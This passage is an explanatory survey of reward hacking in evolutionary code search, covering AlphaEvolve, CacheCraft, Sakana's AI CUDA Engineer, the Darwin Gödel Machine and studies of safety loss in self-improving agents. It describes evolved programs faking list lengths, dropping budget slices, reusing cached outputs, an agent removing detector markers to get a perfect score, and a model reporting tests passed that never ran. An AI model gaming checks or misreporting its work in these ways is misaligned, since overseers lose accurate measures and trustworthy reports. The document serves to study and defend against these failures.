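Suppose a program has to find as many points as possible that satisfy some condition, and the evaluator scores it by calling `len(points)`. For a class like this one, `len` returns the result of the class's own `__len__` method instead of counting the items, so an empty `PointList` would score a million. It would also pass every point-by-point check, because it has no points to check. Testing that the answer is a list (`isinstance(points, list)`) would not help, because Python treats a `PointList` as a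 list.

AlphaEvolve had not changed the user's evaluation function. The function's weakness was that it ran part of the candidate's code to score the candidate, much as GenProg's harness used a patched version of PHP to run PHP's tests. One fix is to have the candidate write its answer as plain text, such as rows of numbers, and have a separate program count the rows.

The AlphaEvolve team already knew of this kind of trick, because before the study candidates had sometimes returned an unexpected type of object that made the evaluation function give a high score. The team had included such patterns in the prompt of a *critique agent*, a language model that reviewed each new experiment before it ran. The agent was good at catching common flaws in participants' set-ups, and the participants found it useful.

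Hacks still commonly appeared once evolution was under way. The agent reviewed the set-up before any candidates had evolved, and it worked from a list of known patterns, so a new trick could easily get past it. Bäuerle and colleagues do not say whether it had reviewed the experiment with the false length. They describe their tools as simple first versions, with limited evidence that they work.

The participants mostly caught the rest by looking at what the programs produced. They examined pictures of the constructions more often than code, and checked whether a rise in the score was larger than rounding error. They also learned to start with short runs, look for cheating, correct the evaluator and start again. One participant logged a series of brief experiments on a single problem before the first run that lasted days. This approach works when a mathematician can recognise a wrong answer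 on sight, but some errors are harder to see, as with Marc Schoenauer's rock layouts, which impressed everyone except the seismic expert.

### A memory policy that discarded nothing

Poudel and his co-authors published the code behind their reward hacks, so their case is much easier to follow. Their project, CacheCraft, concerns the memory a language model uses while processing a long prompt. For every *token*, a word or part of a word, the model stores vectors called keys and values, which it reuses as it generates text. This *KV cache* can take up as much space as the model itself, so engineers look for policies that discard less useful tokens.

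A CacheCraft candidate is a short program that scores each token and returns the positions of the tokens to keep. In the final tests, policies had to discard 88% of the cache, which leaves about 490 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt. The evaluator then measured how well the model did on RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can retrieve information from long prompts.

The team ran OpenEvolve four times for 500 iterations each. The model under test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores 95.7 with its whole cache. The best programs from two of the runs scored 95.6, even though they were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. Because the difference was so small, the team checked which tokens the two programs kept and found that they had kept all of them.

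The cause was the last line of the selection function:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]    # original
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)         # after mutation
```

The function `argpartition` returns the positions of all the tokens, with those of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens last. Suppose four tokens score 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and $k$ is 2. With positions counted from zero, the result could be 1, 2, 3, 0. The slice `[-k:]` takes the last two entries, 3 and 0, which are the positions of the two best tokens. Without the slice, the code would keep all four positions.

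The evaluator treated whatever tokens a candidate returned as the ones to keep, and never checked their number against the budget. It measured only the quality of the answers, and the safest way to preserve quality is to discard nothing. A candidate that deletes most of the cache to meet the budget can hardly do better than one that keeps it all, so it had almost no chance of regaining first place.

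After the team restored the slice in both programs, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best hand-designed method in the same comparison scored 70.6. A plausible explanation for the low second score is that when a policy keeps every token, the formula that ranks them doesn't affect the score, so selection no longer favours good formulas over bad ones.

Nothing suggests that the model planned this. Dropping a slice is an ordinary programming error, and it need not happen often. If half of all 500-iteration runs contain it, and each edit is equally likely to introduce it, the probability $p$ per edit satisfies

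$$(1-p)^{500}=\tfrac12$$

which makes $p$ about one in 700. Two runs out of four is a tiny sample, so this is only a rough figure. But a programmer who reviewed fifty of the model's edits would most likely see nothing wrong, while the search only needs one bad edit and keeps it once it appears.

The team changed the evaluator so that a policy of this kind must return exactly as many positions as the budget allows, with no repeats and none out of range. The evaluator treats a program that breaks any of these rules as invalid instead of giving it a low score, so the program can't enter the archive however well the model answers.

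### The edit to locked code

The second failure happened in a longer run. The team had rewritten the initial program so that the language model would edit only the scoring formula. Comments in the file marked the start and end of the editable block, and the selection function, including its slice, was outside that block. The team planned three runs of 1,500 iterations, but two stalled before saving any results. Each run needed about a week on one GPU, so there was no time to repeat the two that stalled.

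By iteration 1,073, the best program in the remaining run scored 90.7 in a setting that required discarding 83% of the cache. Its formula combined the same three signals as FRC, the policy the team had developed earlier with much more human guidance. FRC scored 91.2 in that setting. At iteration 1,264, a different program took first place with 95.6, again the score of a full cache. The slice was missing from its selection function, even though that function was in the locked part of the file.

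Poudel and colleagues traced this to OpenEvolve. They had assumed that it enforced the markers, but its code for applying the model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file, and the default prompt put nothing off limits. Earlier in the same run, an edit outside the block had cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5. The evaluator evidently still didn't check the number of tokens, so nothing stopped the new program from taking first place.

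In the mathematicians' study, candidates could not change the evaluation function. Here, the experimenters relied on the selection function to enforce the budget, but it was in the candidate's own file.

Poudel and colleagues discarded the result from iteration 1,264 as a measurement artefact and reported the program from iteration 1,073 instead. This was clearly the right choice, since a policy that discards nothing is useless for saving memory. However, people picked the reported program from the run's history after an inspection, so it is not the one the search returned. They call the result suggestive because it rests on a single run.

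They propose a change of about ten lines that would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the block. They also recommend a stronger language model that reasons before it writes, because it would be more likely to keep its edits inside the block without enforcement. They report no test of this, and there is some reason to doubt it. MIRI reports that language models' exploits now involve more steps and more complex ones. It also reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the rate of reward hacking was 70% under a prompt that asked for a solution without shortcuts. A stronger model would probably drop fewer slices by accident, but it might not exploit fewer loopholes overall.

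### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes *kernels*. These are the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's chips. Sakana AI advertised kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, the standard software library for this work.

The typical speed-up in the company's own technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), was much smaller. The system produced kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186. The large figures came from a few operations, some of which appeared to run at least 50 times as fast.

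The system first translates a PyTorch operation into a working kernel, then improves it by evolution. In each round, language models propose four new kernels. The evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and, if they match, scores the kernel by its running time. The next prompt lists up to five kernels that passed, from slowest to fastest, so that the models can infer what makes a kernel fast. A kernel that exploited a flaw in the correctness check would appear last, as the best example to learn from.

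Lange and colleagues say that the system found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. They credit a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to identify the exploit. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that some of the system's kernels were bogus and that a Twitter user had examined them.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of tests for AI systems, describes a fault in KernelBench that would allow this kind of exploit. The benchmark ran the candidate immediately after the reference version, so the right answer could still be in the chip's memory. A kernel that picks up this answer passes the check without doing the calculation, and finishes extremely quickly. This fits a news article by Gareth Halfacree, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100×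 Performance Gains* (2025), which says Sakana AI had to discard some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

The same article quotes a statement that Sakana AI had issued by 24 February, four days after the date on the report. According to the statement, the exploit had worked "in a number of cases", and the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised to its readers, said it had made the evaluator more robust, and promised to revise the paper and its results.

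The revision appeared in September. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels had shown fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

These figures are averages for a newer system on fewer tasks, so they don't directly correct the earlier median of 1.52. A few fake speed-ups also inflate a median much less than a mean. If 197 of 200 kernels run 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch and the other three have fake 100-fold speed-ups, the mean is about 3 while the median is still 1.5.

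Some of the loopholes were in the tasks themselves. One task described in the 2025 audit subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with zero. If the test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the right answer is always zero, and a kernel that writes zeros without reading its input passes. Another task takes the mean of a softmax, a function that turns $n$ numbers into $n$ positive fractions that sum to 1. Their mean is $1/n$ for any input, so a kernel that returns this constant is correct, but its speed-up is worthless because nobody needs the calculation.

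KernelBench also tested each task with only one configuration of inputs. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes a way to specify what a kernel must do, uses the Sakana case as an example. A kernel's declaration implies that it works for every input shape of the declared kind, but the benchmark tested only shapes that the search had already seen. Sakana AI's replacement, robust-kbench, varies the inputs and starting conditions. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies the same principle on a larger scale, comparing the score that coding agents can see with their results on held-out tasks.

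### Checking a published discovery

All these failures involved a score that someone had to trust, but some results of program evolution can be checked without trusting the score. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers* used OpenEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without forming certain patterns. In the simplest version, no two rows and two columns may have ones at all four places where they cross. A 20-by-20 grid has 190 pairs of rows and 190 pairs of columns, so a computer can confirm that it follows this rule with 36,100 simple checks.

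Anyone can run these checks on the printed grid with their own program. Counting the ones would expose a false length, whatever the evolved program did to its evaluator. The grid proves that at least this many ones are possible, but not that more are impossible. Constructions with decimal coordinates, like the circles in Bérczi's example, need more care because two circles may overlap by less than the evaluator's rounding error.

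A kernel or a memory policy comes with no such proof, because the claim that it works includes inputs nobody has tried. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* says a verifier's acceptance is a strong reason to believe a result if the verifier is reliable, and that the method applies only to the parts of science that have one. The Sakana kernels had also passed a verifier, but its reliability was an open question.

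Even a policy that obeys every rule may score well only because it suits the test. FRC discards the tokens it is supposed to, and at high compression it beat the other single-pass methods that Poudel and colleagues compared on RULER. But it did worse than an older method on a benchmark of long-document comprehension. Poudel and colleagues suggest that FRC favours recent tokens, which suits the places where RULER puts the information to be found. In the final run, evolution added only about 0.2 to the initial program's score of about 91.2, by adjusting two of the program's three weights.

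In mathematics, passing every case that the evaluator tries does not prove an evolved rule, because the evaluator tries only finitely many cases and a theorem usually covers infinitely many. Bérczi therefore treats AlphaEvolve's constructions as conjectures or sketches of proofs, and supplies the general argument himself. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another paper from the mathematicians' study, he warns that correctness is inseparable from how the user specifies the score. A human proof removes most of this dependence, since other mathematicians can check it without running AlphaEvolve.

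When neither a certificate nor a proof is possible, outside checks depend on what the developers release. Sakana AI reported that it had checked its top kernels for accuracy and signs of exploitation, but it needed an outsider's help to find the fault. The outsider could help because the company had published its kernels in a collection of more than 17,000 that it described as verified.

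## Agents that rewrite their own code, and search without a fixed goal

AlphaEvolve evolves programs, but the system that prompts the language model and applies its edits stays the same. In 2025 Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia released the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves the programs that do the editing. Each candidate is a *coding agent*, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and change code. Each agent produces offspring by changing its own code.

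### An archive of self-modifying agents

The name *Darwin Gödel Machine* refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will be an improvement. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a realistic program, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a programming benchmark. They assumed that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, because rewriting its own code is a programming task.

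An agent can rewrite the code around its language model, such as its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps, but the model's weights never change. The search begins with one simple agent that has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. At each iteration the system picks a parent at random, favouring agents with higher benchmark scores and fewer working children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the child on ten tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more.

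Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the lineage that led to the best agent, two agents scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. In a version without the archive, which always modified the latest agent, one bad change made later improvements harder and the final result was worse.

After 80 iterations over about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects. A separate run raised the share from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and said that it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. The improvement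 is harder to dismiss than the SWE-bench scores themselves, because the agents before and after used the same language model, and the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which wasn't used to select it.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

In long sessions, the language model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, these false reports stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

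Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for agents that imitated tool output less often. The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function then searched for these markers in the model's own text, where they meant that the model was imitating a tool's output. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for avoiding this and another for using tools in every call to the model, and its final score was the average over the three tasks. The agents could not see the checking function and were told to leave the markers alone.

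Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried ways of dealing with invented output, such as deleting it. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 only two modifications away from the starting agent, but it did so by no longer writing the markers that the checking function looked for, which left the problem unsolved.

Weimer had warned that a program that prints nothing can pass this kind of check. The markers were also in the candidate's own code, just as the selection function that CacheCraft's evolved programs altered was in theirs. A log kept by the surrounding system, out of the agent's reach, would have closed this loophole.

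It is unclear whether the model meant to defeat the check. Its comments in the code describe a switch to a more structured log format, which could be ordinary tidying. But Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, which suggests that the agents used what they knew about the check. They don't say how much more frequent it was.

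The team discovered the trick by reading the code. The archive records each agent's parent and the exact change that produced it, and Sakana AI says this record let the team catch the problem quickly. For Agent 114, the team had only two changes to read. A longer lineage would take more work to check, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for people to oversee. Detection also matters for the rest of the search, because the archive keeps every working agent. An agent that cheats its way to a perfect score is favoured as a parent, and its descendants inherit the disabled detector.

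### Successors in 2026

Several later systems change how the search chooses or tests agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform collectively. This may be a better guide to long-term progress, but it would not have exposed agent 114, because an agent also scores well when its descendants inherit a successful cheat.

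Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let agents also rewrite the procedure that decides what to change next, which the original system had kept fixed. In one experiment, agents evolved by writing reward functions that trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward. They then had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. Agents from a hand-adapted version of the original system often wrote rewards that taught the robot to stand tall, like one of Peter Krčah's motionless towers. The new agents nearly always wrote rewards that taught it to jump, which scores higher. The median score was 0.372 for the new system and 0.348 for the adapted one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

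The new agents still could not edit the benchmark, and in the main experiments they could not edit the rule for choosing parents. The team says its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) criticises these earlier systems because a fixed evaluator is open to reward hacking. Its system lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against reference answers that do not depend on any evaluator. Without those answers, agents and evaluators could evolve to satisfy only each other, so the system's safety depends on the quality of the answers. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the AIDE² system keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Experience with visible checking functions suggests that hiding the evaluation should help, but agent 114 defeated a check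 that it could not see.

### Agents that became less safe as they improved

An agent can also lose good behaviour without exploiting any loophole, because a benchmark usually measures only whether the agent completes its task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use *misevolution* to mean an agent's self-improvement going in an unintended direction. They studied agents that could change their model weights, memory of past tasks, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow to produce an answer).

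The word "evolution" fits some of this work only loosely. A single agent that adds notes to its memory, for example, has no population and no offspring. The workflow experiment is closer to evolutionary computation because its search generated variants and used their scores to decide which to develop.

In the memory experiment, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. In the workflow experiment, an automatic search ran for 20 iterations to improve how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B solved programming exercises. Shao and colleagues then gave both agents requests for harmful code. They also tested a remedy, a short instruction for the memory agent to treat its memories as reference material and for the workflow agent to pay attention to safety.

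| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The evolved workflow looked harmless. It wrote three independent answers and then combined or chose among them, and Shao and colleagues found that this last step tended to favour the more detailed answer, even if it was more dangerous. A rough calculation suggests how much damage this can do. Suppose each answer is a refusal with probability $r$, and the final answer is a refusal only if all three are. If the answers are independent, the workflow refuses with probability

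$$r^3=0.363^3\approx 0.048$$

This is close to the reported 5.6%, though partly by luck, because three answers to the same request are not really independent. Still, a workflow can evidently remove most refusals without any change to the model.

These lost refusals are a negative side effect of a search for better programming. Lehman had expected this kind of side effect to become more common.

Memory also led to reward hacking. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety, which had been stable, collapsed at round 60. In another test, the researchers wrote 40 case histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models with access to these histories often repeated the shortcut against the user's interests. Several did so in more than 60%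 of cases, and no model did so without the histories. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, the test doesn't show how often such histories would appear in real memories.

Changing the model's weights had a similar effect. Models trained on problems they had generated themselves became less safe on every benchmark shown, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

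The evidence on tools is weaker. Agents based on eight language models each faced 25 pairs of tasks, and could make a tool for the first task in a pair and reuse it in the second. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. About half of those failures came from a flaw in the saved tool, and the rest from careless use of a sound one. There is no measurement from before the agents began saving tools, so this failure rate does not show that safety declined.

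Studies from 2026 support the general finding. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-improvement, in three families of models and with two algorithms. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, after which the rates levelled off. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that small losses compound. If safety fell by 1% in each generation, $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, of its original level would remain after 50 generations. This calculation assumes a constant rate of loss, which the measured refusal rates did not show.

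*SEABench* (2026) compared agents with and without self-improvement on 3,435 attempts each. The self-improving agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%), and the others had 833 (24%). The benchmark is designed to find situations that cause trouble, so neither rate is typical of ordinary use. The 24% rate without self-improvement also shows that much of the unsafe behaviour was there before any evolution.

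An unsafe skill does harm only if the agent uses it again. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a new session. A filter on what an agent saves could prevent some of the harm, but it would have to account for context. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) traces some failures to harmless memories, such as how to light something, that became dangerous when the agent applied them in a home.

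### Search with nothing to correct

The Darwin Gödel Machine borrows from open-ended search by keeping poor scorers as possible starting points, but it is still scored on a benchmark. Fully open-ended search has no fixed target. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that this makes safety harder, and they distinguish three things that can differ from one another. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes for, including the absence of harm. The *explicit incentives* are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents develop *agent incentives* of their own.

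In ordinary engineering, the explicit incentive directly translates the objective, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is a guess about what conditions will let something good emerge. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this by treating biological evolution as if its objective had been beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, which has no obvious connection with that objective. Humans acquired hunger and sexual desire, which served reproduction in the past, but they now use birth control.

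When Krčah's creatures grew into towers, he could find the flaw in his fitness formula and write a new one. An open-ended search has no such formula to correct. The experimenter can change the rules of the simulated world, but the effects are hard to predict. Control is also in tension with creativity, because a rule that prevents unwanted results may also prevent the discoveries that justified the search.

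### What one rule produced in Tierra

Tom Ray's Tierra is a small, harmless example. It began with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, and the only explicit incentive was to survive and replicate. Parasites soon appeared that were only 45 instructions long, because they used a neighbour's code to copy themselves.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe an arms race that followed between parasites and hyper-parasites. In Ray's account, a parasite that tried to run a hyper-parasite's copying code lost control of its processor, which the hyper-parasite then used to copy itself. After parasites had died out, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, by passing control of the processor to one another. Cheaters then invaded these groups and seized the processor as control passed between members.

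Ray specified none of these roles. They all depended on one rule, which let a program run code in a neighbour's memory but not overwrite it. An experimenter who wanted only self-sufficient programs could have prevented parasites by banning code sharing, but that would also have prevented hyper-parasites, cooperation and most of the ecology Tierra is known for.

The simulated computer enforced the ban on overwriting on every program, so the ban held throughout. Ray could not predict what would evolve within his rules, but he could be sure that no program would break this one.

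### Unpredictability and its limits

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that open-ended systems need safety research of their own because unpredictability is part of their definition. They adopt an earlier definition, under which a system is open-ended if its products remain both novel and learnable for an observer. Let $M_t$ be the observer's predictive model after the first $t$ products, and $L(M_t,A)$ its error on a product $A$. Novelty means that for any times $t<t'$ there is a later time $t^*>t'$ at which

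$$\mathbb{E}[L(M_t,A_{t^*})]>\mathbb{E}[L(M_t,A_{t'})]$$

In words, an observer who stops learning will always meet something later that is harder to predict. Learnability means that for all $t<t'<t^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(M_{t'},A_{t^*})]<\mathbb{E}[L(M_t,A_{t^*})]$$

so an observer who has seen more products predicts better.

A safety assessment made only at the start can therefore go out of date. But the second condition means that continued observation helps. The definition is also about predicting the product itself, which is harder than predicting whether it is safe. An observer may not know what program will appear next but still know that it will have no network connection.

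Sheth and colleagues also argue, without measured results, that a system cannot have safety, speed and novelty all at once. They reason that checking every product slows the search, and keeping the search close to familiar products makes its results less novel.

### Sandboxes, filters and human choice

Sheth and colleagues give a fair account of the opposing views: too much caution could hold the field back, present systems may be too weak to do much harm, and safety measures are pointless if open-ended systems really are uncontrollable.

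Experiments give good evidence that open-endedness is useful. Removing the archive made the Darwin Gödel Machine worse. In *Hyperagents*, agents had to predict whether conferences would accept research papers. The full system reached a median test score of 0.71, while a version without an archive stayed at zero. Part of that gain came from learning the required answer format, which the version without an archive usually failed to learn.

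Experience with animals suggests that people can sometimes steer evolution. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the breeders who produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. They also cite the cane toads released in Australia, which did great ecological damage and failed to control the pests they were meant for. The breeders confined their animals and chose the parents of each generation, but nobody could recapture the toads once they had spread. This favours keeping evolving systems confined and having people do the selecting, which is roughly what defenders of open-ended search propose.

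Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes (isolated environments) with time limits and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. But a sandbox protects only what is outside it. Agent 114 cheated by changing its own log, which it could do from inside the sandbox. A sandbox also doesn't help if people take a dangerous result out of it. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a scientific discovery system that finds the recipe for a new virus.

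Charles Ofria's first filter in Avida failed because the organisms evolved to pass its separate test, but the one he applied to the population itself worked. Even a reliable filter comes too late if testing a candidate is itself dangerous, as it could be with a physical robot. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore want methods that avoid bad regions of the search altogether. As a simple benchmark, they suggest finding as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

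Human selection is practical when there are few candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in two weeks, and a team could read every change, but nobody could read the tens of thousands of programs in an AlphaEvolve run. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that human selection can take too much human effort, and suggest training a model of people's preferences to do some of it. That would bring back an automatic score, with any loopholes the model has.

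Tierra's ban on overwriting and Ofria's final filter both worked, so these cases don't show that control is futile. The claim that present systems are too weak to do much harm is more plausible. Zhang and colleagues say they are confident that their work was never unsafe, but that scaled-up versions of it could be. That is a reason to study control now, as Ecoffet and colleagues recommend, in systems where a failure does little more than waste a run.

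## What the cases have in common, and where they differ

A creature that moves by falling over and a memory policy that discards nothing have little in common as engineering, but both spread because they left more copies of themselves than their competitors did. An equation from evolutionary biology describes this process exactly, and it applies equally whether or not the designer wanted the result.

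### The Price equation

George Price worked as a chemist and a science journalist before he turned to evolutionary theory. His equation splits the change in a population's average into two parts. Let $z$ be any measurable property of a candidate, such as its height. Let $w$ be its number of offspring divided by the population's average number, so that $w$ averages 1. From one generation to the next, the average of $z$ changes by

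$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The first term is *selection* (Gardner, 2020, *Price's equation made clear*). The covariance is positive when candidates with more of the property tend to leave more offspring. The second term, *transmission*, averages $\Delta z$, the difference in the property between a parent and its average child, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. In an evolutionary algorithm, this term includes the effects of mutation and recombination.

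Suppose four simulated creatures are 1, 1, 2 and 4 metres tall and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring. Their mean height is 2 metres. The covariance is the mean of $wz$ minus the product of the two means:

$$\frac{0\cdot1+1\cdot1+1\cdot2+2\cdot4}{4}-1\cdot2=0.75$$

If mutation makes every child 0.1 metres shorter than its parent, the transmission term is −0.1, and the next generation is 0.65 metres taller on average.

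The designer's intention enters the equation only through $w$. If $z$ is walking ability, and the creatures that fall furthest leave the most offspring, then selection improves walking only to the extent that walking ability correlates with falling far.

Price's equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it can't predict anything by itself. Critics whom Gardner cites compare it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know this, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection in general. Karl Sims could not have used the equation alone to predict that his creatures would grow tall. But it does give a designer reason to ask which properties raise the number of offspring under a particular evaluator, which is a different question from whether the score sounds right.

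The equation also accounts for some side effects. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it for several properties at once. A property that has no effect on $w$ still changes if it tends to occur with one that does. Suppose selection favours detailed answers, with a slope of 0.4, and how dangerous they are has no effect on $w$. If detail and danger each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, one round of selection raises detail by 0.4 and danger by 0.2. The evolved workflow that lost most of its refusals had a final step that favoured detailed answers.

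The transmission term matters because selection has no lasting effect unless offspring resemble their parents. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, points out that standard explanations of why genetic algorithms work had relied on an unstated assumption that the fitness of parents and offspring is correlated. Without this correlation, an evolutionary search cannot make progress and loopholes cannot spread.

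### How fast a loophole spreads

Let $z$ be 1 for a candidate that uses a loophole and 0 for any other, so that the average of $z$ is the fraction $p$ of the population that uses it. Suppose these exploiters outscore everyone else, and two-way tournaments choose the parents. A tournament picks an ordinary candidate only if both entrants are ordinary, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. Without mutation or recombination, the next generation's fraction is therefore

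$$p'=1-(1-p)^2$$

One exploiter in a population of 1,000 becomes about 3% of the population after five generations, 23% after eight, 64% after ten and more than 99.9% after 13. An experimenter who inspects one random candidate in the fifth generation will most likely see nothing wrong, even though exploiters will make up nearly the whole population eight generations later.

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, give a general estimate for this *takeover time*. With $n$ candidates and tournaments of $s$ entrants, it is about

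$$t^*=\frac{\ln n+\ln(\ln n)}{\ln s}$$

generations. For 1,000 candidates and two entrants, this comes to 12.8. A population of a million takes only about 24 generations, so a larger population gives little protection. Tournaments of eight cut the time for 1,000 candidates to just over four generations. Sims ran his experiments for 50 to 100.

The size of the exploiter's advantage is not in the formula, because a tournament depends only on which score is higher. A loophole that adds 0.1% to the score spreads as fast as one that multiplies it by a hundred, provided the exploiter always wins. Goldberg and Deb's estimate covers only selection, not the time the search takes to find the loophole.

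A new exploiter can also die out by bad luck. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, explain that random selection makes a candidate's actual number of copies differ from the expected number. The lone exploiter expects two copies. If the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, it leaves none with probability $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. The probability $q$ that its line dies out at some point satisfies

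$$q=e^{2(q-1)}$$

which gives about 20%. But a search that always keeps a copy of its best genome removes this risk for an exploiter with the top score. Even without that rule, a loophole that mutation finds three separate times has less than a 1% chance of disappearing each time.

Mutation can break a loophole as well as create one. If each copy loses it with probability $u$, the right-hand side of the formula for $p'$ is multiplied by $1-u$, and the fraction of exploiters settles at

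$$p=2-\frac{1}{1-u}$$

A loophole that is lost in one copy out of ten still ends up in about 89% of the population. Selection fails to maintain it only if at least half of the copies lose it.

### When the best score is mostly error

Selection can also go wrong in a single round, without inheritance. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each makes up half of any given score on average, including the highest.

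The best of 1,000 such scores averages about 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. The candidate with the highest true quality averages 3.2, so choosing by score loses almost a third of that quality. A larger search still helps, because the top scorer among a million candidates averages about 3.4 in quality.

This reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than that. A loophole resembles such an error because it usually adds nothing to a score but occasionally adds an enormous amount. Suppose that the error is zero for 999 candidates in 1,000 and 20 for the other one, whatever their quality. A search of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including an exploiter, and the winner's average quality is about 2.3. If the search is ten times as large, the chance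 rises to 63% and the winner's average quality falls to about 1.4.

Much larger searches produce several exploiters and select the best of them, so the winner's quality slowly rises again. Real loopholes can do more damage, as in Robert Feldt's simulator, where the loophole favoured bad braking controllers over good ones.

Checking the score on random candidates would not reveal the danger. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 in the example with normal error and 0.85 in the one with the loophole, so the more dangerous score looks like the better measure. In nine out of ten random samples of 100 candidates, the score with the loophole would look perfect.

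This is one way *Goodhart's law* can arise. The law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. Lehman and colleagues cite it and the similar Campbell's law when comparing evolved loopholes with the corruption of targets in human institutions. They also quote a rule from the laboratory breeding of proteins: "you get what you select for".

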